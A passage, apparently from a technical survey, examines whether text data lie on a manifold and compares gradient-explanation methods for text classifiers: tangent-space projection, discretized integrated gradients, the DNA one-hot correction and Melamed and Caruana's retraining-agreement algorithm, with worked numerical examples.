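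Grammar and meaning restrict which texts people write, but they probably don't confine the texts to a much smaller flat sheet. A flat sheet can represent only exact linear relations, like the one between income and tax, so relations between positions could produce off-manifold directions only if they were exact and linear. "Seagal" often follows "Steven", but the pair can start at any position, and other words fill those positions in other reviews. No fixed equation therefore links the 64 numbers at position 12 to the 64 numbers at position 13.

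If this is right, it weakens the numbers in the theoretical argument. The estimate that 81% of the squared length of an untrained network's gradient lies off the manifold assumed 26,000 off-manifold directions. If most of these directions belong to padding, most of the off-manifold gradient is in rows that hold no words and need no explanation. PCA could also mislead in long reviews. The positions that only long reviews reach have low variance because few reviews fill them, so a PCA projection would discard much of the gradient there even though these positions hold ordinary words.

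Anyone who has the classifier can check this by cutting the reviews into unpadded passages of, say, 50 words, which gives 3,200 numbers per passage, and running PCA on many more than 3,200 passages. If nearly all 3,200 directions have substantial variance, a lower-dimensional linear subspace can't separate real text from other inputs.

### Do separate points form a surface?

Failing to fit a flat surface to text data would not rule out a manifold, because manifolds can be curved. But even a curved manifold requires that inputs can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and texts can't, because any two different texts differ by at least one whole token.

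Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show formally in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that a vocabulary has dimension zero because it is a finite set of points. The same holds for texts of limited length, which also form a finite set. If we treat this set literally as a manifold, the tangent space at every text contains no directions, so projecting a gradient onto it gives zero. People who speak of a text manifold must therefore mean something looser, a smooth surface that the points lie near.

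Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether word vectors lie near such a surface by counting neighbours. If points cover a sheet of paper evenly, doubling the radius around one of them takes in about four times as many points. If they fill a room evenly, it takes in about eight times as many. In general, the count grows as the radius to the power of the dimension, so a plot of log count against log radius is a straight line whose slope is the dimension. Near the token "#" in GPT-2, an early language model, the slope is about 53, so increasing the radius by 1% takes in about 70% more tokens.

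On a smooth surface without an edge, the slope should stay constant as long as the radius is small compared with the curvature. Robinson and colleagues reject the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes by more than chance would explain, at a significance level of 0.001. They also test a more permissive model, called a fibre bundle, which allows the slope to fall as the radius grows but not to rise. A narrow strip of paper fits this model because it has two dimensions at small radii and roughly one at large radii.

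They applied the tests to the input vectors of four open language models. The table gives the number of tokens at which they rejected the manifold hypothesis, and the first quartile, median and third quartile of the estimated dimension around each token.

| Model | Vocabulary | Rejections | Share | Numbers per vector | Dimension at smaller radii | Dimension at larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
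| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 768 | 20, 389, 531 | 8, 14, 32 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 4,096 | 4,096, 4,096, 4,096 | 8, 11, 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 4,096 | 9, 48, 220 | 5, 6, 9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 4,096 | 2, 108, 235 | 2, 5, 145 |

The rejections are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. A test at the 0.001 level rejects a true hypothesis 0.1% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 50 rejections each in GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 each in Llemma and Mistral, close to the counts in the table. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. If that correction covers the whole vocabulary, chance would produce almost no rejections and the counts are strong evidence. If it covers only the several tests at each token, most of the rejections could be due to chance. The smallest p-value in each model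 is more convincing, because it stays below 0.01 even when multiplied by the vocabulary size, which is a strict correction. So each model probably has at least a few tokens where the surface is irregular or very sharply curved, though the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

Robinson and colleagues stress that failing to reject the hypothesis is uninformative. The 99.9% of tokens that passed may lie on a smooth surface, or the test may have had too few neighbours to detect a problem.

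The dimension estimates are stronger evidence against a single smooth surface, and they matter more for projecting gradients. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but in GPT-2 the estimates for the middle half of the tokens range from 20 to 531. Fitting a plane around each token would therefore mean keeping about 20 directions at some tokens and more than 500 of the 768 at others.

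The estimates also depend on the radius. For Llemma, using the smaller radii would mean keeping all 4,096 directions, so projection would change nothing, while using the larger radii would mean keeping about 11 and discarding more than 99%. The value of 4,096 probably isn't a real measurement, because at that slope a 1% larger radius would take in far more tokens than the vocabulary contains. More likely, the nearest tokens are all at almost the same distance.

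Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies but different irregular tokens. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the irregularities depend strongly on how each model was trained. They also suggest that some come from words with several meanings or grammatical roles, such as "affect" and "wins" in GPT-2.

### Whole texts and inner layers

These tests concern the vectors of single tokens, but a text classifier takes a whole sequence of them as input. Sequences from real texts could have a structure that the individual vectors lack, since most sequences of words are not sensible texts.

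In much of the research on the "intrinsic dimension" of texts, a language model turns one text into a cloud of points, one for each token, and researchers estimate the dimension of that cloud. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) recounts that texts written by early GPT models had a lower dimension than human texts, which made them easy to detect, and that the difference has shrunk with newer models. Such an estimate describes a single text, so it doesn't show in which directions a review can change and still be a review.

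Inner layers are more promising because each vector depends on the surrounding words, and there are far more possible vectors than entries in the vocabulary. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, accepts that input vectors violate the manifold hypothesis but proposes that vectors in later layers lie on a smooth surface. Mabrok took about 1,800 vectors per layer from each of six models, whose vectors have 768 to 2,048 dimensions. The estimated dimension of the surface peaked in the middle layers, at between 19 and 22 in every model, or 1 to 3% of the available dimensions.

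The estimates of intrinsic dimension came from a method called TWO-NN, which compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to its second-nearest, r₂. When the intrinsic dimension is high, the two distances are usually almost equal. The estimate for n points is n divided by the sum of log(r₂/r₁) over all the points.

Schulte and Rügamer argue that such estimates don't measure dimension. They show on artificial data that TWO-NN and a related method give estimates far below the true dimension when it is high, and that the shortfall grows with the dimension. They also prove that dimension can't increase from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, as most network layers do. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of nearly every network examined, including the three language models they tested on 10,000 Wikipedia passages.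 In the early layers of those models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1 and raised the estimates.

The theorem fits image networks better than language models. In a language model, the vector at one position also takes in information from other positions, so the set of vectors at that position could gain dimensions even if the set of whole texts doesn't. The rise that Mabrok found therefore doesn't by itself contradict the theorem. But the underestimation remains a problem, as does the fact that finitely many texts produce finitely many vectors at every layer. Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading the estimates as a sign of how evenly the vectors spread over different directions, since they found that this evenness and the estimates rise and fall in a very similar pattern.

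A peak of about 20 is at best a rough guide to how many directions to keep around an inner-layer vector when correcting a gradient. Finding those directions would still take a local plane or an autoencoder. The result would explain how the classifier responds to changes in an inner layer, and those changes would then have to be traced back to words.

### Directions from one word to another

Text changes by whole words, so the directions that matter most for a word are those that lead to its plausible replacements. A step along the gradient rarely lands on a word's embedding, but one can choose another word and measure how much the gradient points towards it.

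Let e_old be the vector of the present word, e_new the vector of a replacement, and g the present word's gradient. Treating the classifier as linear near the text, as gradient explanations do anyway, gives an estimate of how much the swap would change the output:

f(new text) − f(old text) ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

Gradient times input is the special case where the replacement is the zero vector, with the sign reversed. Unlike e_new, which is always a word's embedding, the zero vector normally doesn't correspond to any word.

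The table applies the formula to "poor" and "story" from the invented classifier with two numbers per word. Here f is the score for "negative", and the replacements' vectors are also invented.

| Present word | L2 norm of gradient | Replacement | e_new − e_old | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poor (2, 1) | 0.32 | weak (1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.10 |
| poor (2, 1) | 0.32 | superb (−1, 0) | (−3, −1) | −1.00 |
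| story (0.5, 0.5) | 0.85 | plot (0.4, 0.5) | (−0.1, 0) | −0.06 |
| story (0.5, 0.5) | 0.85 | script (0.7, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.1) | +0.06 |

"Story" has a much larger gradient norm than "poor", but none of its replacements would change the score much, whereas replacing "poor" with "superb" would lower the score by 1. Unlike a norm, these estimated changes also have a sign and a plain meaning.

This approach doesn't require a manifold. Any part of the gradient perpendicular to all the differences e_new − e_old has no effect on the estimates. With ten replacements and 64 numbers per word, the estimates depend on the gradient along at most ten directions. The approach also takes little computation, because a single gradient calculation covers every word in the text, and each further replacement takes one subtraction and one dot product.

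The explanation depends on which replacements the user chooses. If the list for "poor" contained only "weak" and "bad", the word would seem unimportant. Allowing the whole vocabulary would again produce nonsense such as "a Tuesday story line", and the explanation would again reflect how the classifier reacts to texts that nobody writes. A language model that predicts missing words, such as BERT, can supply words that fit the context, though it will also give higher probabilities to common words than to rare ones.

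A more serious weakness of the estimate is that a swap is a large step. The straight line from "poor" to "superb" passes through points that don't correspond to any word, where training doesn't determine the classifier's output. Two classifiers that agree on both versions of the review can therefore give different estimates for the swap. Choosing real words as destinations removes many irrelevant directions but doesn't make the slope towards those words reliable.

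For a single swap, running the classifier on the new text avoids this problem by measuring the change directly. Testing ten replacements for each of 500 words would take 5,000 runs, whereas one gradient calculation gives all the estimates. Running the classifier only on the swaps with the largest estimated effects requires fewer runs, but it can miss a swap whose estimate was wrongly close to zero.

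## Projecting the gradient and rescoring the words

Once we have an estimate of the tangent space, correcting a gradient explanation takes only a few lines of code. The estimate consists of m directions q₁, …, qₘ in the space of whole texts, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the input gradient and write it as one long list g of n × p numbers.
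2. Project it onto the tangent space: Pg = (q₁·g)q₁ + … + (qₘ·g)qₘ.
3. Cut Pg back into n rows of p numbers, one row per word.
4. Score each word by the L2 norm of its row.

In matrix notation, P = q₁q₁ᵀ + … + qₘqₘᵀ. P has n × p rows and n × p columns, and each qqᵀ holds the product of every pair of numbers in q. The norm has to come last because it discards the gradient's direction, which the projection needs.

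### A two-word example

For example, a text might have two words, "the" and "poor", each represented by two numbers, of which only the first varies in the data. The tangent directions are then q₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and q₂ = (0, 0, 1, 0). If the gradient is g = (0.1, 2.0, 0.9, 0.2), the projection is Pg = (0.1, 0, 0.9, 0).

| Word | Gradient | Norm | Projected gradient | Projected norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
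| the | (0.1, 2.0) | 2.00 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| poor | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.92 | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 |

Projecting the gradient moves "poor" ahead of "the", which had the largest plain norm. The classifier's output is sensitive to the second number of "the", but that number doesn't vary in real text. The new order depends on the estimate, though. If PCA had kept the second number of "the" as a third direction, "the" would score 2.00 again, so it's worth repeating the projection with several values of m.

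In this example each tangent direction involves a single word, but P can also mix words. Suppose the first numbers of the two words always rise and fall together. The only tangent direction is then (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2, the projected gradient is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), and both words score 0.5. Even if the classifier ignored "the", so that its gradient was (0, 0), "the" would still score 0.45. Estimating the tangent space separately for each position prevents this mixing, but it also loses any real relation between positions.

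Projection affects gradient-times-input scores less than gradient-norm scores. If the data lie in a linear subspace and P doesn't mix words, each word vector lies in the part of the space that P keeps. The discarded part of the gradient is orthogonal to the word vector, so removing it doesn't change their dot product, which is the word's score. If P does mix words, it moves credit between them but leaves the total over the text unchanged.

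For inputs of 32,000 numbers, P is as large as the table of covariances in PCA, about 4 gigabytes, but it doesn't need to be stored. Storing 6,000 directions takes 192 million numbers, or about 0.8 gigabytes, and step 2 uses them one at a time. A local plane with 30 directions takes less than 4 megabytes, but every text needs its own. If the estimate discards fewer directions than it keeps, storing the discarded ones and subtracting g's components along them takes less memory.

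### Why projected explanations agree

Anders and colleagues call the result a tangent-space-projected explanation. They proposed it as a defence against the manipulation they had proved possible, in which someone changes the gradient without changing any output on the data. The defence works because slopes along the manifold depend only on outputs at points on it, so two classifiers with the same output at all of those points have identical projected gradients.

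This guarantee requires the outputs to match everywhere on the manifold. Two classifiers trained on the same reviews match only roughly, and a small difference in output can accompany a large difference in slope. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(100t) to a classifier's output, where t measures distance along the manifold, changes the output by at most 0.01 but changes the slope by up to 1.

Projection also requires an accurate estimate of the tangent space. The manipulated loan classifier had an off-manifold gradient of length about 1,077. If the estimated tangent space were tilted by only a tenth of a degree towards that gradient, the projection would retain an off-manifold component of about 1.9, about twice the weight of 0.9 on gender. Projection is therefore least reliable where the off-manifold component is largest, unless the estimate is very accurate.

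On images, Anders and colleagues' estimates were good enough to undo most of the manipulation. Projected explanations from the networks they had trained to produce the number 42 looked much like those from the original networks. The projected explanations were also less noisy than the plain ones.

They then attacked the projected explanations directly by training a network to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the original's, plus γ times the squared difference between its projected explanation and the 42. On FashionMNIST, the projected explanations were considerably harder to manipulate than plain ones, both with γ = 4 and with the more aggressive γ = 9. This is to be expected, since changing the slopes along the manifold also changes the outputs there, which the first term penalises. But resistance to manipulation doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because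 one that ignored the classifier altogether would also resist every attack of this kind.

The same correction works for other gradient methods. For gradient times input, Anders and colleagues project the gradient before multiplying. For integrated gradients, each gradient along the path should in principle be projected onto the tangent space at its own point, but most points on the path are not on the manifold and have no tangent space. They instead use the tangent space at the actual input for every gradient, and find that this makes the explanations more robust.

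### How much of an explanation lies along the data

Bordt and colleagues divided a gradient's on-manifold length by its total length to get its fraction in the tangent space. The same ratio can be computed for any explanation. It lies between 0 and 1, and the right baseline is the value for a random vector rather than 0. On average, a random vector's squared length is spread evenly over all d dimensions, so the k dimensions of the tangent space contain k/d of it, and the vector's fraction in the tangent space is about √(k/d).

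| Data | k | d | Random baseline √(k/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated digits, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 1,024 | 0.10 |
| The same digits enlarged to 256 × 256 | 10 | 65,536 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 144 | 3,072 | 0.22 |
| IMDB reviews, using the PCA estimate | 6,000 | 32,000 | 0.43 |

A fraction of 0.43 would be strong evidence of alignment for the enlarged digits but no evidence for IMDB reviews. If real text fills every dimension, the fraction is 1 for any explanation.

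Bordt and colleagues compared the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They used six image datasets: the two sets of digits, handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST), CIFAR10, chest X-rays and retina scans. All four methods beat the random baseline on every dataset, and the plain gradient was always the lowest of the four. Gradient times input came first on CIFAR10 and on the small digits, where its average fraction was 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the plain gradient. SmoothGrad came first on EMNIST and both medical datasets.

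Some of this may have little to do with the classifier. Multiplying a gradient by an image copies some of the image's structure into the explanation. For example, the explanation becomes zero wherever a pixel is zero. This could raise the fraction of the explanation that lies in the tangent space even if the gradient contained no more information than before.

People preferred the explanations with higher fractions. In one part of the user study, participants saw the plain gradient and gradient times input for CIFAR10 photographs and chose the one that better highlighted the object. They chose gradient times input 217 times out of 300 and the plain gradient 36 times. The average fractions were 0.43 and 0.27. In another part, they compared two explanations of the same digit and chose the more structured one. They chose the one with the higher fraction 315 times out of 600 and the other 143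 times, although the average fractions were close, at 0.38 and 0.32.

These results, too, concern only plausibility. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues claimed that alignment makes explanations more "structured and explanatory". In a shorter version of the paper from 2023, they claim more narrowly that it makes explanations "perceptually-aligned", meaning that they have visual structure that people can interpret.

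In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues ranked the pixels of the small digits only by how much each pixel lies in the tangent space, without using a classifier. They tested this ranking with the remove-and-retrain benchmark, which deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new classifier on the damaged images and measures how much accuracy falls. The ranking beat all four explanation methods because nearly everything that varies in these images is part of the digit. Bordt and colleagues point out that it would fail on images that also contain irrelevant objects. Most film reviews contain a lot of irrelevant material, such as plot summary and the names of actors, and all of it varies along the manifold.

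Changing how the classifier is trained can also make its gradient more aligned. Adversarial training raised the fraction on all four datasets where Bordt and colleagues tried it, and it prevented the decline they had seen late in ordinary training. The 2023 version cites earlier work in which other forms of robust training also produced gradients with visible structure. But retraining produces a new classifier, whose gradient can't explain the decisions of one already in use. The gradient of a network trained on random labels also became somewhat aligned, which suggests that alignment partly reflects the images themselves rather than what distinguishes the classes.

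### Four DNA letters and 30,000 words

For sequences of symbols, part of the off-manifold direction is known exactly. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, apply this to networks that take DNA sequences as input. Each position is represented by four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. The four numbers always add up to 1, so changing one real sequence into another never moves them in the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), which raises all four equally. To remove that direction from the gradient, they subtract the average of the four derivatives at each position from each of the four.

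Suppose a position holds an A and has the gradient (0.9, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4). The average is 0.6, so the corrected gradient is (0.3, −0.1, 0, −0.2). The correction subtracts the same amount from all four derivatives, so the estimated effect of replacing A with C stays at −0.4. The score for A under gradient times input falls from 0.9 to 0.3, because the old score measures A against a position where all four numbers are zero, which no sequence contains, while the new one measures it against the average of the four letters.

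Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters, in which they planted short patterns, called motifs, that determine the label. They therefore knew which positions mattered. They trained four network designs 50 times each from different random starting weights, and explained them with the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over several baselines. They compared the explanations with the planted motifs in three ways and report a consistent, substantial improvement.

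The first comparison, cosine similarity, had to improve. Majdandzic and colleagues subtract 0.25 from each letter's probability in the correct answer, so the four numbers at each position add up to zero and have no component along (1, 1, 1, 1). Removing that component from the gradient shortens the gradient without changing its dot product with the answer, which raises any positive cosine. The other two comparisons, which test how well the scores separate motif positions from the rest, are better evidence because they could have got worse.

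Majdandzic and colleagues also measured the angle between the gradient and the plane of allowed changes. The table compares their results for the artificial data with the share expected if gradients pointed in random directions in four dimensions.

| Angle to the plane | Share of positions measured | Share expected from random directions |
|---|---|---|
| more than 30° | 20–40% | 39% |
| more than 45° | 10–20% | 18% |
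| more than 60° | 5–15% | 6% |

Majdandzic and colleagues conclude that the learned function is often largely aligned with the plane. But the plane spans three of the four dimensions, so even a random gradient is usually close to it. The measured gradients don't look much better aligned than random ones. Majdandzic and colleagues also found that larger starting weights made the off-plane part larger, as the theory of frozen weights predicts.

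They found similar angles in networks trained on real measurements of where proteins bind to DNA. Nobody knows the correct explanation for those data, so they used the average gradient of 50 networks as a stand-in. This comparison is also biased in favour of the correction. If the off-plane parts are random, they mostly cancel in the average, so removing them from a single network's gradient brings it closer to the average even if neither highlights the right letters.

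Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying the correction to gradients for DNA, since it takes one line of code and they rarely saw it make an explanation look worse. It does much less for words. With a vocabulary of 30,000, each position has 30,000 numbers that add up to 1, and the correction still removes only one direction. It would remove 25% of the squared length of a random gradient for DNA, but about 0.003% for words. Any of the four letters can usually appear at a given position in a DNA sequence, whereas most of the 30,000 words would turn a sentence into nonsense, and the correction keeps all the directions that lead to those words.

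The correction doesn't change gradient norms for word vectors, because the differences between thousands of word vectors normally span all 64 dimensions and leave no direction to remove. It affects only gradient times input, where it compares each word with the average word vector instead of the zero vector. That can change the scores noticeably if the average is far from zero, but it doesn't make them depend only on plausible texts.

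### Keeping integrated gradients close to real words

Some methods for text compute the gradient at more realistic points instead of discarding part of it. They build on integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from the baseline to a word vector, and almost none of the points on that line correspond to actual words.

*Jacobian Scopes* shows what can go wrong there with an example in which the language model LLaMA-3.2 predicts the word "liberal". The plain gradient norm traces the prediction to "Columbia" earlier in the sentence, but integrated gradients attribute it mostly to the first few tokens. Near the zero baseline, the gradients are very large and concentrated on early positions almost regardless of the words in them, so they dominate the average. Halfway along the path, function words such as "and" often score highest.

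In tests that deleted the highest-scoring tokens, the plain gradient norm beat integrated gradients in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Integrated gradients did better in all four combinations with Qwen models, so which method works better seems to depend on the model. These models were predicting the next word, and a classifier may behave differently.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a path that passes close to real words. From the current word, the method picks an anchor among the nearest words in the vocabulary. It then adjusts the anchor's vector so that each coordinate lies between the word's and the baseline's, and the adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path. The method repeats this from the anchor for a set number of steps. The word's score is the sum, over all steps, of the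 gradient times the change in the vector.

The adjustment leaves the points near words but not exactly on them. The average distance to the nearest word fell by about a third, from 0.344 to 0.227, for DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) on SST2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews.

To test the scores, Sanyal and Ren hid the highest-scoring 20% of words and measured the change in the log of the predicted label's probability. A more negative change means the hidden words mattered more. For DistilBERT on IMDB, the change was −0.446 with integrated gradients and −0.878 with the new method, so hiding the words cut the probability to about 64% and 42% of its original value, respectively. By their count, the new method beat the other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Human judges also ranked its highlights higher than those of integrated gradients.

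It is less clear that closeness to words caused the improvement. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between closeness and the log-probability result averaged only 0.32. Choosing each anchor at random from the whole vocabulary gave −0.834 on IMDB, which is 90% of the gain.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, found that the choice of baseline matters more. Sanyal and Ren had used the padding token's vector. BERT and similar models also have a mask token, which replaces hidden words during pretraining, so they have learned to treat it as a missing word. Enguehard tested both methods with both baselines, along with a new method that moves one word at a time from the mask token's vector to the word's real vector while leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The table gives the change in log probability for DistilBERT.

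| Method | SST2, padding | SST2, mask | IMDB, padding | IMDB, mask | Rotten Tomatoes, padding | Rotten Tomatoes, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.95 | −1.96 | −0.47 | −1.50 | −0.42 | −0.54 |
| Sanyal and Ren's path | −1.22 | −1.69 | −0.81 | −0.78 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| One word at a time | −1.99 | −2.02 | −2.16 | −1.95 | −0.75 | −0.53 |

Across the three models, three datasets and three measures, Sanyal and Ren's path beat the straight line in 25 of 27 comparisons with the padding baseline, but lost 26 of 27 with the mask baseline. Enguehard concludes that this undermines the idea that gaps between words are an important problem. At the least, a path near real words doesn't make up for a poor baseline.

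Moving one word at a time did best overall, and Enguehard attributes this to keeping the rest of the sentence intact. But this method doesn't need gradients. Enguehard notes that a word's scores, summed over its dimensions, equal the classifier's output for the full text minus its output with that word masked. That sum is the word's final score, apart from a scaling factor shared by all the words, so running the classifier once on the full text and once with each word masked gives the same ranking. For a review of 500 tokens, that takes 501 runs instead of 25,000 gradient computations at Enguehard's 50 steps per word. The test also hides high-scoring words, so scores based on hiding words can be expected to do well.

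Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, place evenly spaced points on the straight line and look for an anchor word near each one, which keeps the path from wandering. They use the mask token as the baseline. They report −1.65 for DistilBERT on SST2, compared with −0.95 for integrated gradients and −1.23 for Sanyal and Ren's method. However, all their SST2 figures for integrated gradients are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with the padding baseline, so the comparison seems to change both the path and the baseline. Enguehard's figure for the straight line with the mask baseline, −1.96, is better than the new method's. The same is true in five of the six combinations of model and dataset that the two papers share, although the papers used different samples of IMDB reviews.

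The new path is also hard to integrate accurately. The word scores should add up to the difference in output between the text and the baseline, but for sentiment classification their sum was off by a median of 15 to 31%. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured larger errors for Sanyal and Ren's method, from 30 to 110%.

A model can also learn the baseline as part of its main task. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a diffusion language model, which is trained to generate text by filling in masked tokens. Any position can be masked, so the model is trained on the mask token throughout the text. It is not trained on the blends between the mask token and the word, because each token in training is either masked or not. The paper nevertheless describes the whole path from the mask token to the word as made up of states the model was trained on.

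### Full projection for text classifiers

None of these studies applies a full tangent projection to a text classifier. Anders and colleagues tested projection on the loan classifier and on images, and suggested language for future work. Bordt and colleagues tested it only on images. The DNA correction removes only one known direction. The path methods change where the gradient is computed but keep all of it, including any off-manifold part. Sanyal and Ren considered learning a smooth space of texts and drawing paths through it, as others had done for RNA, but left this for later because such a space is hard to model.

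The procedure would run on any text classifier that has word vectors. But with PCA on unpadded passages, it might return the gradient almost unchanged, because the words at each position probably vary in every dimension. A local plane or an autoencoder would remove more of the gradient, but errors in the estimated directions could reorder the words as easily as a real correction would. These studies don't measure how often projection would change the top words in a real review, or whether the new top words would be the ones the classifier had used.

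## Finding reliable word gradients by retraining the classifier

Projection needs an estimate of the tangent space, which is hard to obtain for text. Melamed and Caruana propose avoiding projection by training the same kind of classifier several more times from different random starting weights. They keep the words whose gradients point in nearly the same or opposite direction each time.

All the copies learn from the same texts, so their slopes along the data should be similar. Off the data, a copy's slopes depend mostly on its starting weights, so they should differ between copies. A direction that appears in every copy therefore probably comes from the data.

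The method is coarser than projection because it keeps or discards each word's gradient as a whole. Melamed and Caruana call a word's gradient mostly off-manifold if most of its coordinates are. They think a coarse method is good enough because no attacker is trying to fool it, unlike in the defence against adversarial examples. They expect a mostly off-manifold gradient to be long, because of the frozen starting weights, and to have a low cosine similarity with the same word's gradient in the copies, so their algorithm tests for both.

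### Algorithm 1

The user supplies the classifier to explain, t retrained copies of it, a norm threshold T and the number k of words to highlight. For each text, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute the input gradient of the explained classifier, with one row gⱼ per word.
2. Compute the input gradient of every copy for the same text. Write gⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ for the row of word j in copy i.
3. Keep only the words whose gradient in the explained classifier is shorter than T.
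4. Give each remaining word an agreement score, αⱼ = (|cos(gⱼ, gⱼ⁽¹⁾)| + … + |cos(gⱼ, gⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾)|) / t.
5. Return the k words with the highest scores.

The table works through an invented example with two numbers per word, two copies, T = 0.6 and k = 2.

| Word | Gradient | Norm | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Agreement score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| worse | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.85 | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.98 | removed in step 3 |
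| poor | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.99 | highlighted |
| gets | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.50 | (0.3, −0.4) | (−0.1, 0.5) | 0.22 | not highlighted |
| plot | (0.02, 0.01) | 0.02 | (−0.2, −0.1) | (−0.4, −0.2) | 1.00 | highlighted |

The method works as intended for "poor", whose gradient is similar in all three networks, and for "gets", whose gradient changes direction from one network to the next. The other two words show weaknesses. The algorithm discards "worse" because its gradient is long, even though that gradient is consistent across the copies. It ranks "plot" first, although the explained classifier barely responds to that word and both copies respond in the opposite direction.

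Step 4 makes sense only if all the networks use the same word vectors. Suppose a copy of a network gives the same output for every text, but its word vectors are all rotated by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Its gradient for "poor" rotates too, from (0.3, 0.1) to (−0.1, 0.3), and the cosine between the two gradients is 0. The two classifiers then get the lowest possible agreement score even though their outputs are identical.

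Networks that learn their word vectors from separate random starts will differ in this way, because nothing in training determines which coordinate carries which meaning. Melamed and Caruana specify that the copies have different starting weights, but not whether those include the word vectors. Copying the explained classifier's word vectors into every new network and keeping them fixed during training would avoid this problem. If the copies already have their own vectors, one could instead compare the estimated effects of replacing the word with each entry on a fixed list of other words. Those estimates, (e_new − e_old)·g, stay the same when a network's word vectors and gradients rotate together.

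### Reading the threshold off a histogram

Melamed and Caruana reason that T should be of order 1/√p, which is 0.125 for p = 64. This estimate leaves the constant open, so they recommend looking at the distribution of the norms. In a histogram of the word-gradient norms for IMDB, they saw a clear gap around 0.1 and chose that as the threshold. They describe many norms below 0.1, most norms in a middle section, and a few larger ones. They connect the middle section with the many off-manifold dimensions they had found, which suggests that it lies above the threshold and that the method discards most words before checking agreement.

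They used 0.1 again for their other classifier, which detects malicious scripts written in PowerShell, a language for automating administrative tasks. They report a clear cut at 0.1 in that histogram too, with much shorter bars to the right. Both histograms leave out norms below e⁻³. Taken literally, that is about 0.05, so the plots would omit half of the range below the threshold. If it is shorthand for 0.001, they omit very little.

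Melamed and Caruana write that the norms are "normalized using L∞ norm for convenience". The L∞ norm of a list is its largest absolute value, and there are two plausible ways to apply it here:

- Measure each word's gradient by its largest entry instead of its L2 length. The threshold is then an absolute one.
- Compute the L2 norm of every word's gradient, then divide these norms by the largest one in the text. The threshold is then a tenth of the largest norm.

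Either reading can remove more words than the other. Suppose a text has three words whose gradients each have a single non-zero entry, of 5, 0.4 and 0.3. The absolute threshold removes all three words. The relative threshold removes only the first, because the other two entries become 0.08 and 0.06 after division by 5. If the entries are 0.08, 0.05 and 0.004 instead, the absolute threshold removes nothing, while the relative threshold removes the first two words.

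The effect of an absolute threshold also depends on whether the user differentiates the logit or the probability. The gradient of a probability f is the gradient of the logit multiplied by f(1 − f), which is about 0.01 when the classifier is 99% sure. A word whose gradient has a norm of 5 for the logit then has a norm of about 0.05 for the probability, so switching from the logit to the probability moves it below the threshold. A relative threshold doesn't have this problem, but it always removes the word with the longest gradient.

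Neither version follows from the theory of frozen weights. Under that theory, the off-manifold part of the whole text's gradient is long, about 0.64 on the IMDB figures, but isn't concentrated in particular words. If the 26,000 off-manifold directions were spread evenly over 500 positions, each word would have 52 of them and an off-manifold part about 0.64/√500 ≈ 0.03 long. An absolute threshold of 0.1 would then keep these words. A relative threshold would remove nearly all of them if the off-manifold parts dominated, because random vectors with 52 entries differ in length by only about 10%. A gap in the histogram must therefore have another cause. The classifier may react much more strongly to some words than to others, which is what a gradient explanation is supposed to reveal.

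Experiments on images also cast doubt on the idea that long gradients are left over from the starting weights. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) found that ordinary training on four datasets made the gradients of image classifiers at least ten times as large, with values uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If a leftover part is no longer than the original gradient, it can account for at most about 1% of the trained gradient's squared length. This comparison used whole gradients of image networks, so it doesn't rule out a leftover part in a text classifier, but it suggests that most of a long gradient can come from training.

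The agreement score can do without leftover weights. It needs only that off-manifold slopes differ from run to run, whatever causes the difference.

### Checking Theorem 3.1

To show that off-manifold gradients differ between runs, Melamed and Caruana return to the two-layer network of Melamed and colleagues. They take two such networks, trained on data from the same flat subspace but with independent starting weights, and compare their gradients at the same input. Let g̃₁ and g̃₂ be the off-manifold parts. As before, d is the number of input dimensions, ℓ the number of off-manifold dimensions and m the number of hidden neurons. Theorem 3.1 states that

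P(|g̃₁·g̃₂| ≥ √(2ℓ)/d) ≤ e^(−ℓ/16) + 2e^(−m/2)

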